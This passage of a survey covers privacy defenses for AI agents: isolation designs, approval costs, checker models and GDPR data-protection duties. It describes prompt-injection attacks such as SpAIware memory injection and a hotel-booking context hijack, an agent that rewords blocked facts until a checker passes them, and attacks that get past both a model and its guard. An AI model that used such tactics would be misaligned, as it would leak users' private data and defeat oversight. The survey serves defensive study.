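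The researchers explain that FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often, 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01 for the others. This probably accounts for only part of the gap. Under the consent rule, the agent asked 0.98 times per run and shared something in 63.8% of runs. If FlowSeal's agent had been as successful each time it asked, it would have shared something in about

$$0.71\times\frac{63.8\%}{0.98}\approx46\%$$

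of runs. The actual figure was 32.7%, so some consent requests probably led nowhere even though the owner was willing.

### Approvals as a cost

Many agents already rely on the user to catch dangerous actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read files in the Visual Studio Code editor without asking, but it asks before using most other tools. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests of isolation ignored this reliance on the user. Those tests compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected agent that could take any action without approval, though in practice a person would have to approve many of those actions.

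They therefore count approvals. Let $v_i$ be the number of actions in task $i$ that the policy can't clear automatically. The share of $n$ tasks that an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each is

$$C_k=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i:\text{the agent completes task } i \text{ and } v_i\leq k\,\}\bigr|$$

$C_0$ is the share of tasks the agent completes without interrupting the user, and $C_\infty$ is the share it completes if the user will answer any number of requests.

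The paper's own design, Prudentia, adds three things to FIDES. The planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can avoid plans that will need approval. It has to explain why it needs hidden data before reading it. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, such as an email containing a ten-item to-do list, instead of approving each action that follows from it.

These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

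| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. By this measure, isolation requires less of the user's attention, because the labels show which actions don't need a person's review.

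Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed about three times as many approvals.

It may also be smaller for privacy than for prompt injection. The policy in these tests lets the agent send data without approval if the recipients may read it or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it, so an agent that overshares on its own wouldn't trigger a request. A policy that checked every recipient would catch more of these disclosures but would ask the user more often. Kolluri and colleagues also decided against letting users release private data in advance, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so the user would have to approve each one separately.

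Endorsement has its own risk. Once the user endorses the email with the to-do list, the system treats any instruction hidden in it the same way as the real items, so one careless approval can authorize every action that follows.

### Approval fatigue

People who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite research by Stanton and colleagues (2016) and Seidling and colleagues (2011), which predates today's tool-using agents. In their own experiments, which had no human participants, they counted the requests an agent would make and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the malicious ones.

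The evidence on fatigue is therefore much weaker than the evidence on how many requests each design makes. A user who gets seven requests will probably read them more carefully than one who gets fifty, but these experiments don't show how many harmful requests either user would approve. This matters for most of the isolation designs, because AirGapAgent, GAAP, Progent and FlowSeal all ask a person when a task needs something their rules don't allow.

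The wording of a request also affects the user's decision. In Prudentia, code decides when to ask the user, so an attacker can't suppress the request. But the request may include text the attacker wrote, such as a hotel's explanation of why it needs a diagnosis. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the user the data's source and labels, but leave the design of such requests to future work.

### Extra time and money

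Shim and colleagues found that runs with FlowSeal took an average of 7.45 seconds, 37% longer than the 5.44 seconds for an agent with no defense. The price rose 18%, from 9.2 to 10.9 cents. They took these measurements during the shared-work attack, when FlowSeal blocks drafts and the agent has to rewrite them, so the overhead may be lower in ordinary use.

Kolluri and colleagues estimated the cost of running AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent with label checks cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents per task, depending on the setting. FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents and Prudentia 3.9 to 6.3 cents. Prudentia was roughly four to ten times as expensive as the ordinary agent. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs.

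The comparison of FIDES and Prudentia measured turns, or rounds of the agent loop, rather than running time. With o4-mini, a small reasoning model, FIDES took 1.2 to 1.3 times as many turns as the ordinary agent, and Prudentia took 1.9 to 3 times as many. Most users would probably accept a slower agent if it interrupted them less, at least for work it can do in the background.

### Where isolation did not reduce task quality

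By contrast, Abdelnabi and colleagues report that task quality on ConVerse stayed about the same or improved with the dual firewalls, even though the agent saw less of the user's data and none of the provider's original wording.

This may be because the firewalls remove distractions. An agent that receives a hotel's price and dates without the sales talk has less to lead it away from the user's request. Kolluri and colleagues saw something similar on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 63.9% of the Reddit tasks. The ordinary agent, which the planted text often confused, completed 36.1%. Isolation can therefore help an agent finish its work during an attack. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and both are data-independent.

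The firewall result also depends on a narrow domain, such as travel booking. Abdelnabi and colleagues say language could not be restricted this way in a general-purpose application such as a search assistant, because the model has to read ordinary web pages.

ConVerse suits this approach particularly well because the provider's agent offers options from a catalog and the benchmark checks how much of the required plan is completed. If the firewall dropped a hotel's question about step-free access, the plan could still count as complete. The result is good evidence that firewalls can work for bookings and similar tasks, but it may not hold for work where the important information is hard to predict.

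### Comparing designs and models

The completion rates in this section can't produce a ranking of the designs, because they measure different things:

| Result | What the researchers compared it with | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, 8 points higher with GPT-4o | An ordinary agent under the same checks | The cost of the checks themselves |
| CaMeL, 13 points lower with GPT-5.5 | An agent without CaMeL | Any policy on private data |
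| FlowSeal, 3.5 points lower | A prompt-based defense | Requests for sensitive data |
| Prudentia, 72.7% with no approvals | Agents that ask for approval | Disclosures the policy never questions |

FIDES, CaMeL and SPA all have results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, but those results aren't directly comparable. Costa and colleagues used one agent, Peters-Gill and colleagues used several, and SPA's designers split each task into a conversation. They also used different models and policies. A fair comparison would run every design with the same model, labels and limit on approvals, and would measure privacy leaks in the same runs.

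Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they suggest that isolation reduces task completion less when the planner is better. The loss from FIDES's machinery fell from 23.7 points with GPT-4o to 6.3 with o1. On the AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 40 points and GPT-5.5's by about 13. With no approvals, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks with GPT-4o and 72.7% with GPT-5.

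The trend has exceptions. On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21 points for Claude Fable 5 and 17 for GPT-4.1, although Fable 5 still completed slightly more tasks. Better models can avoid some losses by not confusing variables, not reading files they don't need, and writing programs with more branches. But if the user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list and the policy forbids acting on untrusted text, even a perfect planner has to ask the user or leave the task undone.

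## Combining trained judgment with system limits

A system limit doesn't have to settle everything an agent says. It can rule out the worst disclosures and leave the model to choose among the remaining messages. Let $B$ contain every combination of messages that the limits would let the agent send during a task, and let $H(x)$ be the harm that combination $x$ would do. If ordinary code enforces the limits correctly, then whatever the third party writes,

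$$\text{harm}\leq\max_{x\in B}H(x)$$

Training can't lower this maximum, because an attacker may find an input that makes the model pick the worst option. It can still reduce the harm in a typical conversation, since a well-trained model usually picks a better option. Shrinking $B$ lowers the maximum but may also remove the message the task needs.

### FlowSeal with parts removed

In FlowSeal, code intercepts outgoing tool calls and a separate model checks the text. Shim and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, then repeated the shared-work attack and the harmless requests. The results offer some evidence of how much trained judgment and system limits each contribute.

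| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No guidance to the acting model | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Content checker always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Content checker always blocks | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Without the interceptor, the acting model still had FlowSeal's instructions and privacy tools, but nothing forced a check. The guidance helped by itself, since the model leaked less than the agent with the SPR identity check, which leaked 52.2% of items, but it still leaked more than a quarter of them.

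The always-allow version leaked almost as much as the version with no interceptor. Nearly all of the interceptor's protection in this test therefore came from the checker's reading of the text, so the bound above holds only when the checker is right.

Because the checker blocked every message, the acting model's good judgment made no difference. Every recipient in the test was unknown to the system and the data's owner ignored requests for consent, so no useful message could be sent. If the owner answered, some tasks would go through. The 1.3% leak rate is odd for a version that blocks everything, and the paper doesn't explain it. The model that counted the leaks may have made mistakes. Differences of a point or so in this table probably mean little.

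The 8.8% figure is the most informative about the acting model, because the interceptor and checker were still running. With guidance, the checker let through about 2% (0.5/24.9) of what would otherwise have leaked. If it had missed the same share without guidance, the leak rate would have been at most 2%, even if the agent had tried to send every sensitive item. The actual rate was 8.8%, so the guidance must have done more than reduce the number of attempted disclosures.

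Retries are a likely explanation. The researchers also removed the advice to request consent instead of trying again, which accompanies a blocked call. Without it, the agent may keep rewording a fact until some version gets past the checker, whose main weakness is paraphrase.

These tests covered only prompting against a single attack. The study didn't include a model trained for discretion, which might help more or less than the guidance did.

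### Where to put the main defense

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper first published in May 2026 and since revised, argues that developers should trust the model no more than an operating system trusts the programs it runs. Its writers, from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, note that attackers repeatedly got around defenses built into image classifiers, and they see the same pattern in language models. They also examine eleven real attacks on agents and classify all of them as failures to control information flow. Because they chose the attacks and analyzed them afterward, their analysis is better evidence that controlling information flow is relevant than that a workable limit would have stopped each attack.

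Their argument about improvement over time is stronger. If someone removes an allowed action from an explicit policy, and the enforcement works, everything the policy already forbade stays forbidden. Prompts don't guarantee this, as the SPR defenses showed, and neither does training.

One objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any confinement, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The paper argues that the confinement in that case was incomplete, which seems right. But the incident also counts against relying on limits alone, because the limits failed in runs where OpenAI had disabled some of the model-level safeguards, leaving little restraint from the model itself.

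OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) treats training as the first defense. Most attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to a third party. The trained model refuses in most of the cases OpenAI knows of, and system controls handle the rest. OpenAI doubts that filters on incoming text can stop these attacks, because the successful ones now look like ordinary business messages. One from 2025 posed as a follow-up on restructuring documents, and in testing it worked half the time with a particular user request. To catch such an attack, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the relevant facts.

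The post gives no refusal rate, and a company can count only the attacks it knows about. OpenAI doesn't claim that training will be enough. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes be deceived, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Defense in depth means using several layers of protection and expecting each to fail sometimes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe three layers for agents: training at the model level, isolation and checks on actions at the system level, and approvals and monitoring at the user level. Advocates of trained judgment and advocates of system-level isolation both accept layered defense, but they disagree about which layer has to hold when the others fail.

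The systems position is stronger for disclosures that can be ruled out in advance, such as sending a diagnosis to a hotel, because a leak can't be undone and a rule against it has almost no downside. It is weaker when the decision to share information depends on the conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages can't express what "sensitive" means in context, and it leaves interpretation and planning to the model.

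### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave developers and users the rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, encounters content an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way data could be sent out. He is scornful of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

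Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision from a person or some other reliable check. Meta's example is a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's details. A person confirms each reservation or deposit, and the agent may open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composed.

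A developer can apply this rule from a list of tools, without predicting what the model will do. But the rule only addresses prompt injection. An agent that deals only with trusted parties satisfies it and can still tell a hotel about a guest's anxiety disorder, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The hotel agent also needs all three properties in almost every exchange, because it uses the user's data to answer a stranger's messages. Applied strictly, the rule would require the user to approve almost every reply, and Meta admits that people may confirm warnings blindly.

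Notion's chief information security officer proposed splitting the three capabilities up instead. Tsao, in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*, a 2026 talk, describes a design called Causal Isolation Architecture:

1. Separate components read untrusted instructions, hold private data and communicate with the outside.
2. Only typed abstractions, meaning values in a predefined form, cross from one component to another.
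3. A release judge removes exact facts but keeps useful guidance, depending on how far the system trusts the requester and how sensitive the source is.

The component with the medical file might pass only "step-free room: yes" to the component that writes to the hotel, so the second component would never receive the surgical record.

Tsao reports no observed leaks and 83% to 100% utility in a limited test with OpenAI and Anthropic models, while comparable single agents leaked private facts. The abstract doesn't give the number of tests, which matters because zero leaks in $n$ independent tests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true leak rate of up to about $3/n$, or 3% for 100 tests. Notion describes its own product's safeguards as layered guardrails and permissions that users manage. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that no agent system, including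 Notion's, was secure against such attacks.

### What developers deploy

OpenAI and Meta describe most of the safeguards below for their own products, tools or recommended designs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code's safeguards.

| Safeguard | Example | What makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | ChatGPT | The acting model |
| Separate checking model | Meta's Prompt Guard, which flags likely injections | A model, if the developer lets its verdict block the input |
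| Checking model plus rules | Claude Code, which also has permission rules and an optional sandbox | A model for the assessment, code for the rules and sandbox |
| Check on web addresses | ChatGPT | Code, then sometimes the user |
| Restricted mode | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Code |
| Site limits | A list of allowed domains in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Code, from a list the user sets |
| Recipient limits | Meta's suggested email agent, which writes freely only to trusted people | Code, or the user for anyone else |
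| Confirmation | Apps inside ChatGPT, when they try to communicate unexpectedly | The user |

The address check guards against a leak that users rarely notice. In an attack called SpAIware, hidden instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made its Mac app load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's conversation written into the image's address. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes OpenAI's defense, which relies on an index of public web addresses built by a crawler with no access to user data. Before the agent loads an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site or asks the user.

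OpenAI rejected a plain list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect to an attacker's site, and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people stop reading them. The index could in principle leak data too, because an attacker could publish one page for each possible answer, wait for the crawler to find them, and see which one the agent opens.

Lockdown Mode is much stricter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or turns off features including live web access, connected services, file downloads and Agent Mode. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. In *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's warning that a hidden instruction in a stored page can still affect the answer. OpenAI began rolling out the mode to personal accounts in June 2026. The mode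 offers good protection for someone reading confidential files, but a user who wants an agent to book a hotel would probably have to turn it off.

When a user asks an agent in these products to message a hotel, the trained model still decides whether the message should include a diagnosis, sometimes with the user confirming the decision. None of these safeguards makes that decision in code. The address check covers links, searches and bookmarks, and site and recipient limits approve a destination without considering the contents.

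### An allocation for the hotel agent

A developer could divide the hotel agent's data by how much harm a wrong disclosure would do and how much the decision whether to share it varies between bookings. The developer can withhold data from the agent if it is harmful to leak and almost never needed. The model can decide when the answer varies but a mistake would do little harm. The user should see the cases that are both sensitive and hard to predict.

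| Data | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis and surgical records | Withheld outright | An ordinary booking doesn't need them |
| Payment card number | Withheld from the model, and code enters it in the chosen hotel's form after the user confirms the price | The model needs to know only that a card exists |
| Maximum budget | Coarsened to "affordable" or "too expensive" for each offer | The agent has to compare prices, but the hotel could exploit the figure |
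| Home address | Coarsened to a city, with the full address referred to the user | Some hotels need it for an invoice |
| Name, dates and breakfast | Left to the model | The hotel needs them, and little harm follows from sharing them |
| Peanut allergy | Left to the model | It matters if the hotel serves food, which the agent may learn only by asking |
| Need for step-free access | Referred to the user | It hints at a health problem, and its relevance depends on the building |
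| Anything else the hotel requests | Referred to the user | Nobody has judged it in advance |

Code would also restrict the agent's messages to the hotel the user chose, so a hidden instruction couldn't send the same data elsewhere.

Suppose the travel company's agent now claims that the hotel has a medical team that must know of any condition. Even if the acting model accepts this claim, it can disclose the allergy but not a diagnosis, because it doesn't have access to one. It can pass the request to the user, and the software should then show which item the hotel wants and label the explanation as the hotel's claim. Unless the user approves more, the hotel can learn at most the guest's name, dates, meal needs, allergy and city, plus whatever it infers about the budget.

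What the hotel can infer from the agent's answers needs a separate limit. If the hotel knows that the guest's maximum is one of 128 whole-euro prices, and the agent will say whether the guest can afford any price the hotel suggests, the hotel can find the maximum with seven questions, because $2^7=128$. Three questions that each halve the range leave 16 possibilities. Code should therefore count the answers, since a model that handles each question sensibly may not detect the pattern.

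Within these limits, training still makes a noticeable difference to the user. A model with good discretion asks for a quiet room without giving a reason and doesn't mention the allergy to a hotel with no kitchen. Before interrupting the user, it also looks for an answer it is free to give. The table is debatable. For example, a wheelchair user may prefer to approve sharing their need for step-free access with all hotels once, instead of being asked each time.

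### When the model and its checker fail together

Adding a second model reduces leaks by less than the two error rates suggest if the same message fools both. The chance of a leak in an attack is

$$P(\text{leak})=P(\text{model discloses})\times P(\text{checker misses it}\mid\text{model discloses})$$

As a hypothetical example, the acting model and the checker might each fail 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of attacks succeed. If a story that fools the acting model also fools the checker 60% of the time, 3% succeed, twelve times as many. A developer who measured the checker's 5% failure rate by testing it only on ordinary leaks would not discover this higher rate.

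Shared input is the best-documented cause. In the live Notion test described earlier, PrivacyChecker approved a leak because it relied on the same attacker-written page as the agent. FlowSeal's checker doesn't read that page.

A shared model family is a plausible second cause. Two models with similar training may overlook the same paraphrase or consider the same detail harmless. The evidence for this is thin, and Shim and colleagues don't compare checkers from the same family with checkers from another. Using a different developer's model also isn't a reliable fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers got past both a model and its guard by combining two attacks, one optimized for each. Changing what the checker reads, or replacing it with code where a rule is enough, seems more reliable than changing who made it.

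Even a single checker can give different answers about the same text. In one of Shim and colleagues' logs, the agent reworded some clinical notes vaguely and asked FlowSeal's checker in advance whether they were safe. The checker approved them, but when the agent tried to put the text on the shared page, the interceptor ran the same kind of check again, which blocked the edit. The inconsistency prevented a leak in that run, but an agent that keeps rewording and resubmitting a blocked fact gives the checker another chance to err each time. A cap on rewrites, after which the software refuses or asks the data's owner, would limit those chances.

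## Whether trained behavior can meet the legal duty of data protection by design

A company that runs a hotel-booking agent must decide which disclosures to leave to the model and which to control in code. In the European Union, that decision has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Lawmakers wrote the GDPR years before tool-using language models existed, so some of its effects on agents are clear from the text and others depend on interpretation.

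### What the GDPR requires

The main duty falls on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, including storing, retrieving, reading and disclosing it.

Article 25 covers data protection by design and by default. Paragraph 1 requires the controller to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the data protection principles into practice effectively. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risk to people. The duty applies both when the controller chooses a design and while the system is running.

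Paragraph 2 requires the controller to take measures to ensure that, by default, it processes only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores the data and who can access it.

Three other provisions matter for agents:

- **Article 5(1)(c)**, data minimization: personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires.
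- **Article 5(2)**, accountability: the controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the principles.
- **Article 32**, security: controllers and processors must provide security appropriate to the risk, which includes regularly testing whether their measures work.

A breach of Article 25 or 32 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the principles in Article 5, the limits are €20 million and 4%.

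In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, Bygrave (2017) criticized Article 25 for being unclear about how to achieve its goals. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, tried to clarify this in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*. The EDPB doesn't prescribe particular measures, but it expects controllers to show that their measures have the intended effect, for example with performance indicators. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they are a good indication of how authorities will apply Article 25.

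Some authorities describe the duty more strictly. In its training text *Data protection by design and by default in GDPR*, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority tells controllers to design systems with "the most privacy friendly approach". Article 25 requires only appropriate measures, so a controller could reasonably argue that a slightly less private design is lawful if the most private one would make the agent useless.

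### Who has the duty

A firm that gives its employees an agent for booking business travel is the controller because it decides what the data is for. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, considers this kind of arrangement and treats a company that supplies the whole agent as a processor, meaning that it handles data on the firm's behalf. If the supplier uses the bookings for its own purposes, such as training its models, it becomes a controller for that use. A hotel is a separate controller of the names and dates it receives.

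By contrast, a private traveler who connects their own mailbox to an agent normally has no duty under Article 25, because the GDPR doesn't apply to people who process data for purely personal or household purposes. Recital 18, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the regulation, makes clear that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for such personal use.

The provider of a consumer agent is a controller at least for what it decides itself, such as how long to keep memories or whether to reuse conversations. It is less clear whether the provider is also the controller for each email the agent sends at the user's request. The user chose the purpose, but the provider decided almost everything about how the agent reads the mailbox and writes the message. The AEPD's guidelines don't answer this question because they exclude domestic use.

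The mailbox also contains other people's data. A friend who wrote to the traveler about a divorce has GDPR rights too and never agreed to let an agent read the email.

The company that trains a model is often not the controller that has to comply with Article 25. A travel firm, for example, usually can't retrain the model it buys, although it can choose between models, test them and limit their access to data. Recital 78 only encourages product makers to take data protection into account. A firm that relies on a model's trained discretion therefore needs good evidence from the supplier or has to produce its own.

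### Training can count as a measure

Article 25 does not exclude training a model to be discreet. It gives pseudonymization, which replaces identifying details with codes, only as an example of a measure. The EDPB guidelines accept anything from advanced technology to basic staff training. If teaching a receptionist what not to tell callers counts as a measure, training a model to withhold the same kind of information probably does too. This is an interpretation, but the text supports it well.

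An example from the AEPD also supports the view that trained behavior can help meet the duty. An organization needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, which would expose everyone else on it, or ask the organizer about that one name. According to the AEPD, minimization depends on how the process is designed and what instructions are given, whether a person or an agent does the work. An agent that has learned to ask about one name would process less data because of its training.

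The duty also doesn't demand perfect results. A model that sometimes makes a mistake isn't automatically an unlawful choice.

But a measure has to be effective, and how effective depends on the harm a failure could cause. The privacy-trained models described earlier still leaked information between about 6% and 34% of the time, depending on the metric. That might be acceptable for a guest's breakfast preferences, but it would be very hard to defend for psychiatric diagnoses, which the GDPR gives extra protection as a special category of data.

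### Whether training is enough

The main argument against relying on training alone concerns what happens before the model writes anything. Suppose a traveler asks an agent to book a hotel for the dates of their flight, and the software puts the last 200 emails into the model's context. The argument then has four steps:

1. Retrieving the emails and having the model read them is processing.
2. The purpose is to book a hotel.
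3. Data minimization allows only the processing that this purpose requires.
4. Most of the 200 emails have nothing to do with the hotel, so the controller has already processed too much, even if the model reveals none of it.

The first and third steps follow directly from the regulation. If the fourth step is right, training the model to reply discreetly can't correct the violation, because training doesn't change what the software gave it to read.

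The agent has to search the mailbox to find the flight confirmation, and a search processes every email too, so the argument, taken strictly, would prohibit a search box. It would also prohibit AirGapAgent's minimizer, which has to read the user's whole profile. Hiding data from one of the models doesn't exempt an isolated system from the minimization principle.

However, the need to search a mailbox doesn't justify every way of searching it. Under Recital 39, a controller should process personal data only if it couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The agent could search the mail server for messages from airlines and give the model only the three that match. The server already stores the mailbox, so this search doesn't expose the other 197 emails to anyone new. Sending all 200 to a remote model may expose them to another company, leave copies in its logs, and let any instructions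 hidden in them influence the agent.

The AEPD similarly applies minimization to each operation as well as to the task as a whole. In its example of an agent that answers email, the step that checks the draft's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name. The step that sends the message needs the name but doesn't need to analyze the content. By the same reasoning, the step that finds the flight may scan the mailbox, while the step that writes to the hotel needs only the dates.

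A provider could still argue that a keyword search misses too much. If the traveler's sister booked the flight and mentioned it in a long family email, a model reading 200 messages may find the date when a search for airlines does not. The broader reading may then be necessary, but it should happen only after the narrow search fails. Some tasks, such as sorting every message into folders, require the whole mailbox from the start.

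A model's discretion about what it outputs can't satisfy the minimization principle on its own, because the principle also covers the data the model receives. That conclusion follows closely from the text, but how much input a particular task justifies is a matter of interpretation. The argument therefore doesn't prove that giving a model a whole mailbox is always unlawful.

Article 25(2) strengthens the case for system limits because it covers defaults, the settings that apply if the user changes nothing. All five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested had memory on by default, so their providers would need to explain which specific purpose requires storing each kind of fact. Even if they trained a model not to mention a user's miscarriage, they would still need a reason for storing it.

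The state of the art also matters, and the EDPB ties it to technology available on the market, so it changes over time. Commercial products already limit the sites, recipients and connected accounts an agent can use, and a controller that ignored these limits would need a good reason. FlowSeal, a research design from September 2026, probably doesn't set the legal standard yet. A controller can also consider a measure's cost, although it is debatable whether that includes the tasks an isolated agent fails to complete.

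Training alone could be enough for a low-risk agent that receives only a name, a phone number and a dinner time, because it has few opportunities to overshare. But someone has limited the data this agent receives, so even here the protection doesn't come entirely from training.

### Proving that a measure was appropriate

The leading case on proof arose from a cyberattack on Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. A woman whose data the attackers had exposed sought compensation for her fear that someone would misuse it. She lost at first. According to the law report by ICLR, a publisher of court decisions, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union several related questions, including whether a breach alone could show that the agency's security was inadequate.

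The Court answered them in December 2023 in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, case C-340/21. Four parts of the ruling matter most for agents:

- A breach doesn't by itself prove that the controller's measures were inappropriate.
- In a claim for compensation, the controller has to prove that they were appropriate.
- The national court has to examine the measures in substance, considering the actual risks and how the controller put the measures into practice.
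- A controller doesn't escape liability just because a third party caused the harm. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event.

The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes this as the Court's first judgment specifically on the regulation's security requirements. These points are settled law for Article 24 (the controller's general responsibility) and Article 32 (security). Applying them to Article 25 is an interpretation, but a fairly safe one, because Article 5(2) also requires the controller to demonstrate that it limits data to what is necessary.

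The ruling helps a company that relies on a model's trained discretion, because one leaked diagnosis wouldn't by itself decide the case against it. But the company would have to explain why training was an appropriate safeguard for that data. It couldn't do this just by stating that the model "respects privacy" or by citing an average leak rate from tests in which nobody tried to manipulate the model.

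The company also could not simply blame a travel agent that lied about a hotel's medical team, because context hijacking is a known attack and a court could ask what the company did to prevent it. The ruling allows a company to show that it took every appropriate precaution, which should be easier if its own agent never had the diagnosis or if code blocked the message.

Regulators have already issued large fines for poor design under Article 25. In December 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach of Facebook. Facebook had a feature that let people see their own profile as another person would see it. When combined with this feature, a video-upload tool issued a digital key that gave full access to the other person's account, and attackers used such keys to get into about 29 million accounts. The fine included €130 million for violating Article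 25(1) and €110 million for violating Article 25(2).

The case involved ordinary software, so it is only an analogy for a language model. But a tool for uploading a video had access to far more than it needed, and many agents have a similar fault.

### What regulators have said about agents

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that an agent's design and architecture affect how data protection law applies to it. The ICO listed risks including agents that process more personal information than their instructions require, purposes set too broadly so that an agent can do open-ended tasks, and the concentration of personal information in assistants. Its examples of poor implementation include an agent connected to databases it doesn't need and one with no control over further sharing.

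Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's report is expressly not guidance. *ICO tech futures report* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, nevertheless advises organizations to give agents only the access they need and to enforce that limit through the technical architecture.

The ICO has since become firmer about consumer products. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, William Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, wrote that developers must build in privacy by design and default from the start and be able to show on an ongoing basis that they comply. He warned that the ICO will act against organizations that rush to market without considering privacy risks or giving users meaningful controls. He also acknowledged that agents raise new legal questions, for example about access permissions that change as the agent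 works. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

The guidelines from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, are more detailed. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, calls the AEPD the first such authority in Europe to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The AEPD wants agents to process only strictly necessary data and to "minimize, isolate and protect" it at each stage, from what they perceive to what they do.

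The AEPD also adopts a version of the rule of two that Meta proposed for agents. Its example is an agent that receives email from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and replies automatically. The AEPD says this configuration "should not be allowed" unless a person supervises the agent's actions, and it makes no exception for a well-trained model.

This is the clearest regulatory statement against relying on trained discretion alone, but the AEPD describes the rule as a minimum threshold focused on cybersecurity and the whole document as an introductory study. A controller that broke the rule would have to justify that to the AEPD, but it wouldn't have broken the GDPR for that reason alone.

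In other passages, the AEPD gives trained behavior a supporting role. Its possible measures include alignment controls, which check an agent's intermediate steps against policies and regulations. It distinguishes turning off stored memory from telling the agent in a prompt to ignore that memory. It warns against assuming good intentions or infallible systems, and advises controllers to design for errors and abuse.

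The most relevant recent European text, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers a different activity, collecting web data to train models. This draft for public consultation suggests meeting the minimization principle with precise collection criteria, filters that exclude certain kinds of data before collection, and more filtering afterward. By analogy, this supports limiting what an agent's software retrieves as well as what its model reveals.

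In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB said it plans to publish joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the EU's AI Act and data protection law interact. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists data minimization among the main topics from its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025.

### Proposed changes and the UK's version

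In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI systems, subject to safeguards. Another would allow limited processing of special-category data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states have to agree on a text before the amendments can become law.

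The proposal contained no new wording for Article 25. A clearer legal basis would help a provider justify having an agent read email at all, but the provider would still have to limit the agent to the email it needs.

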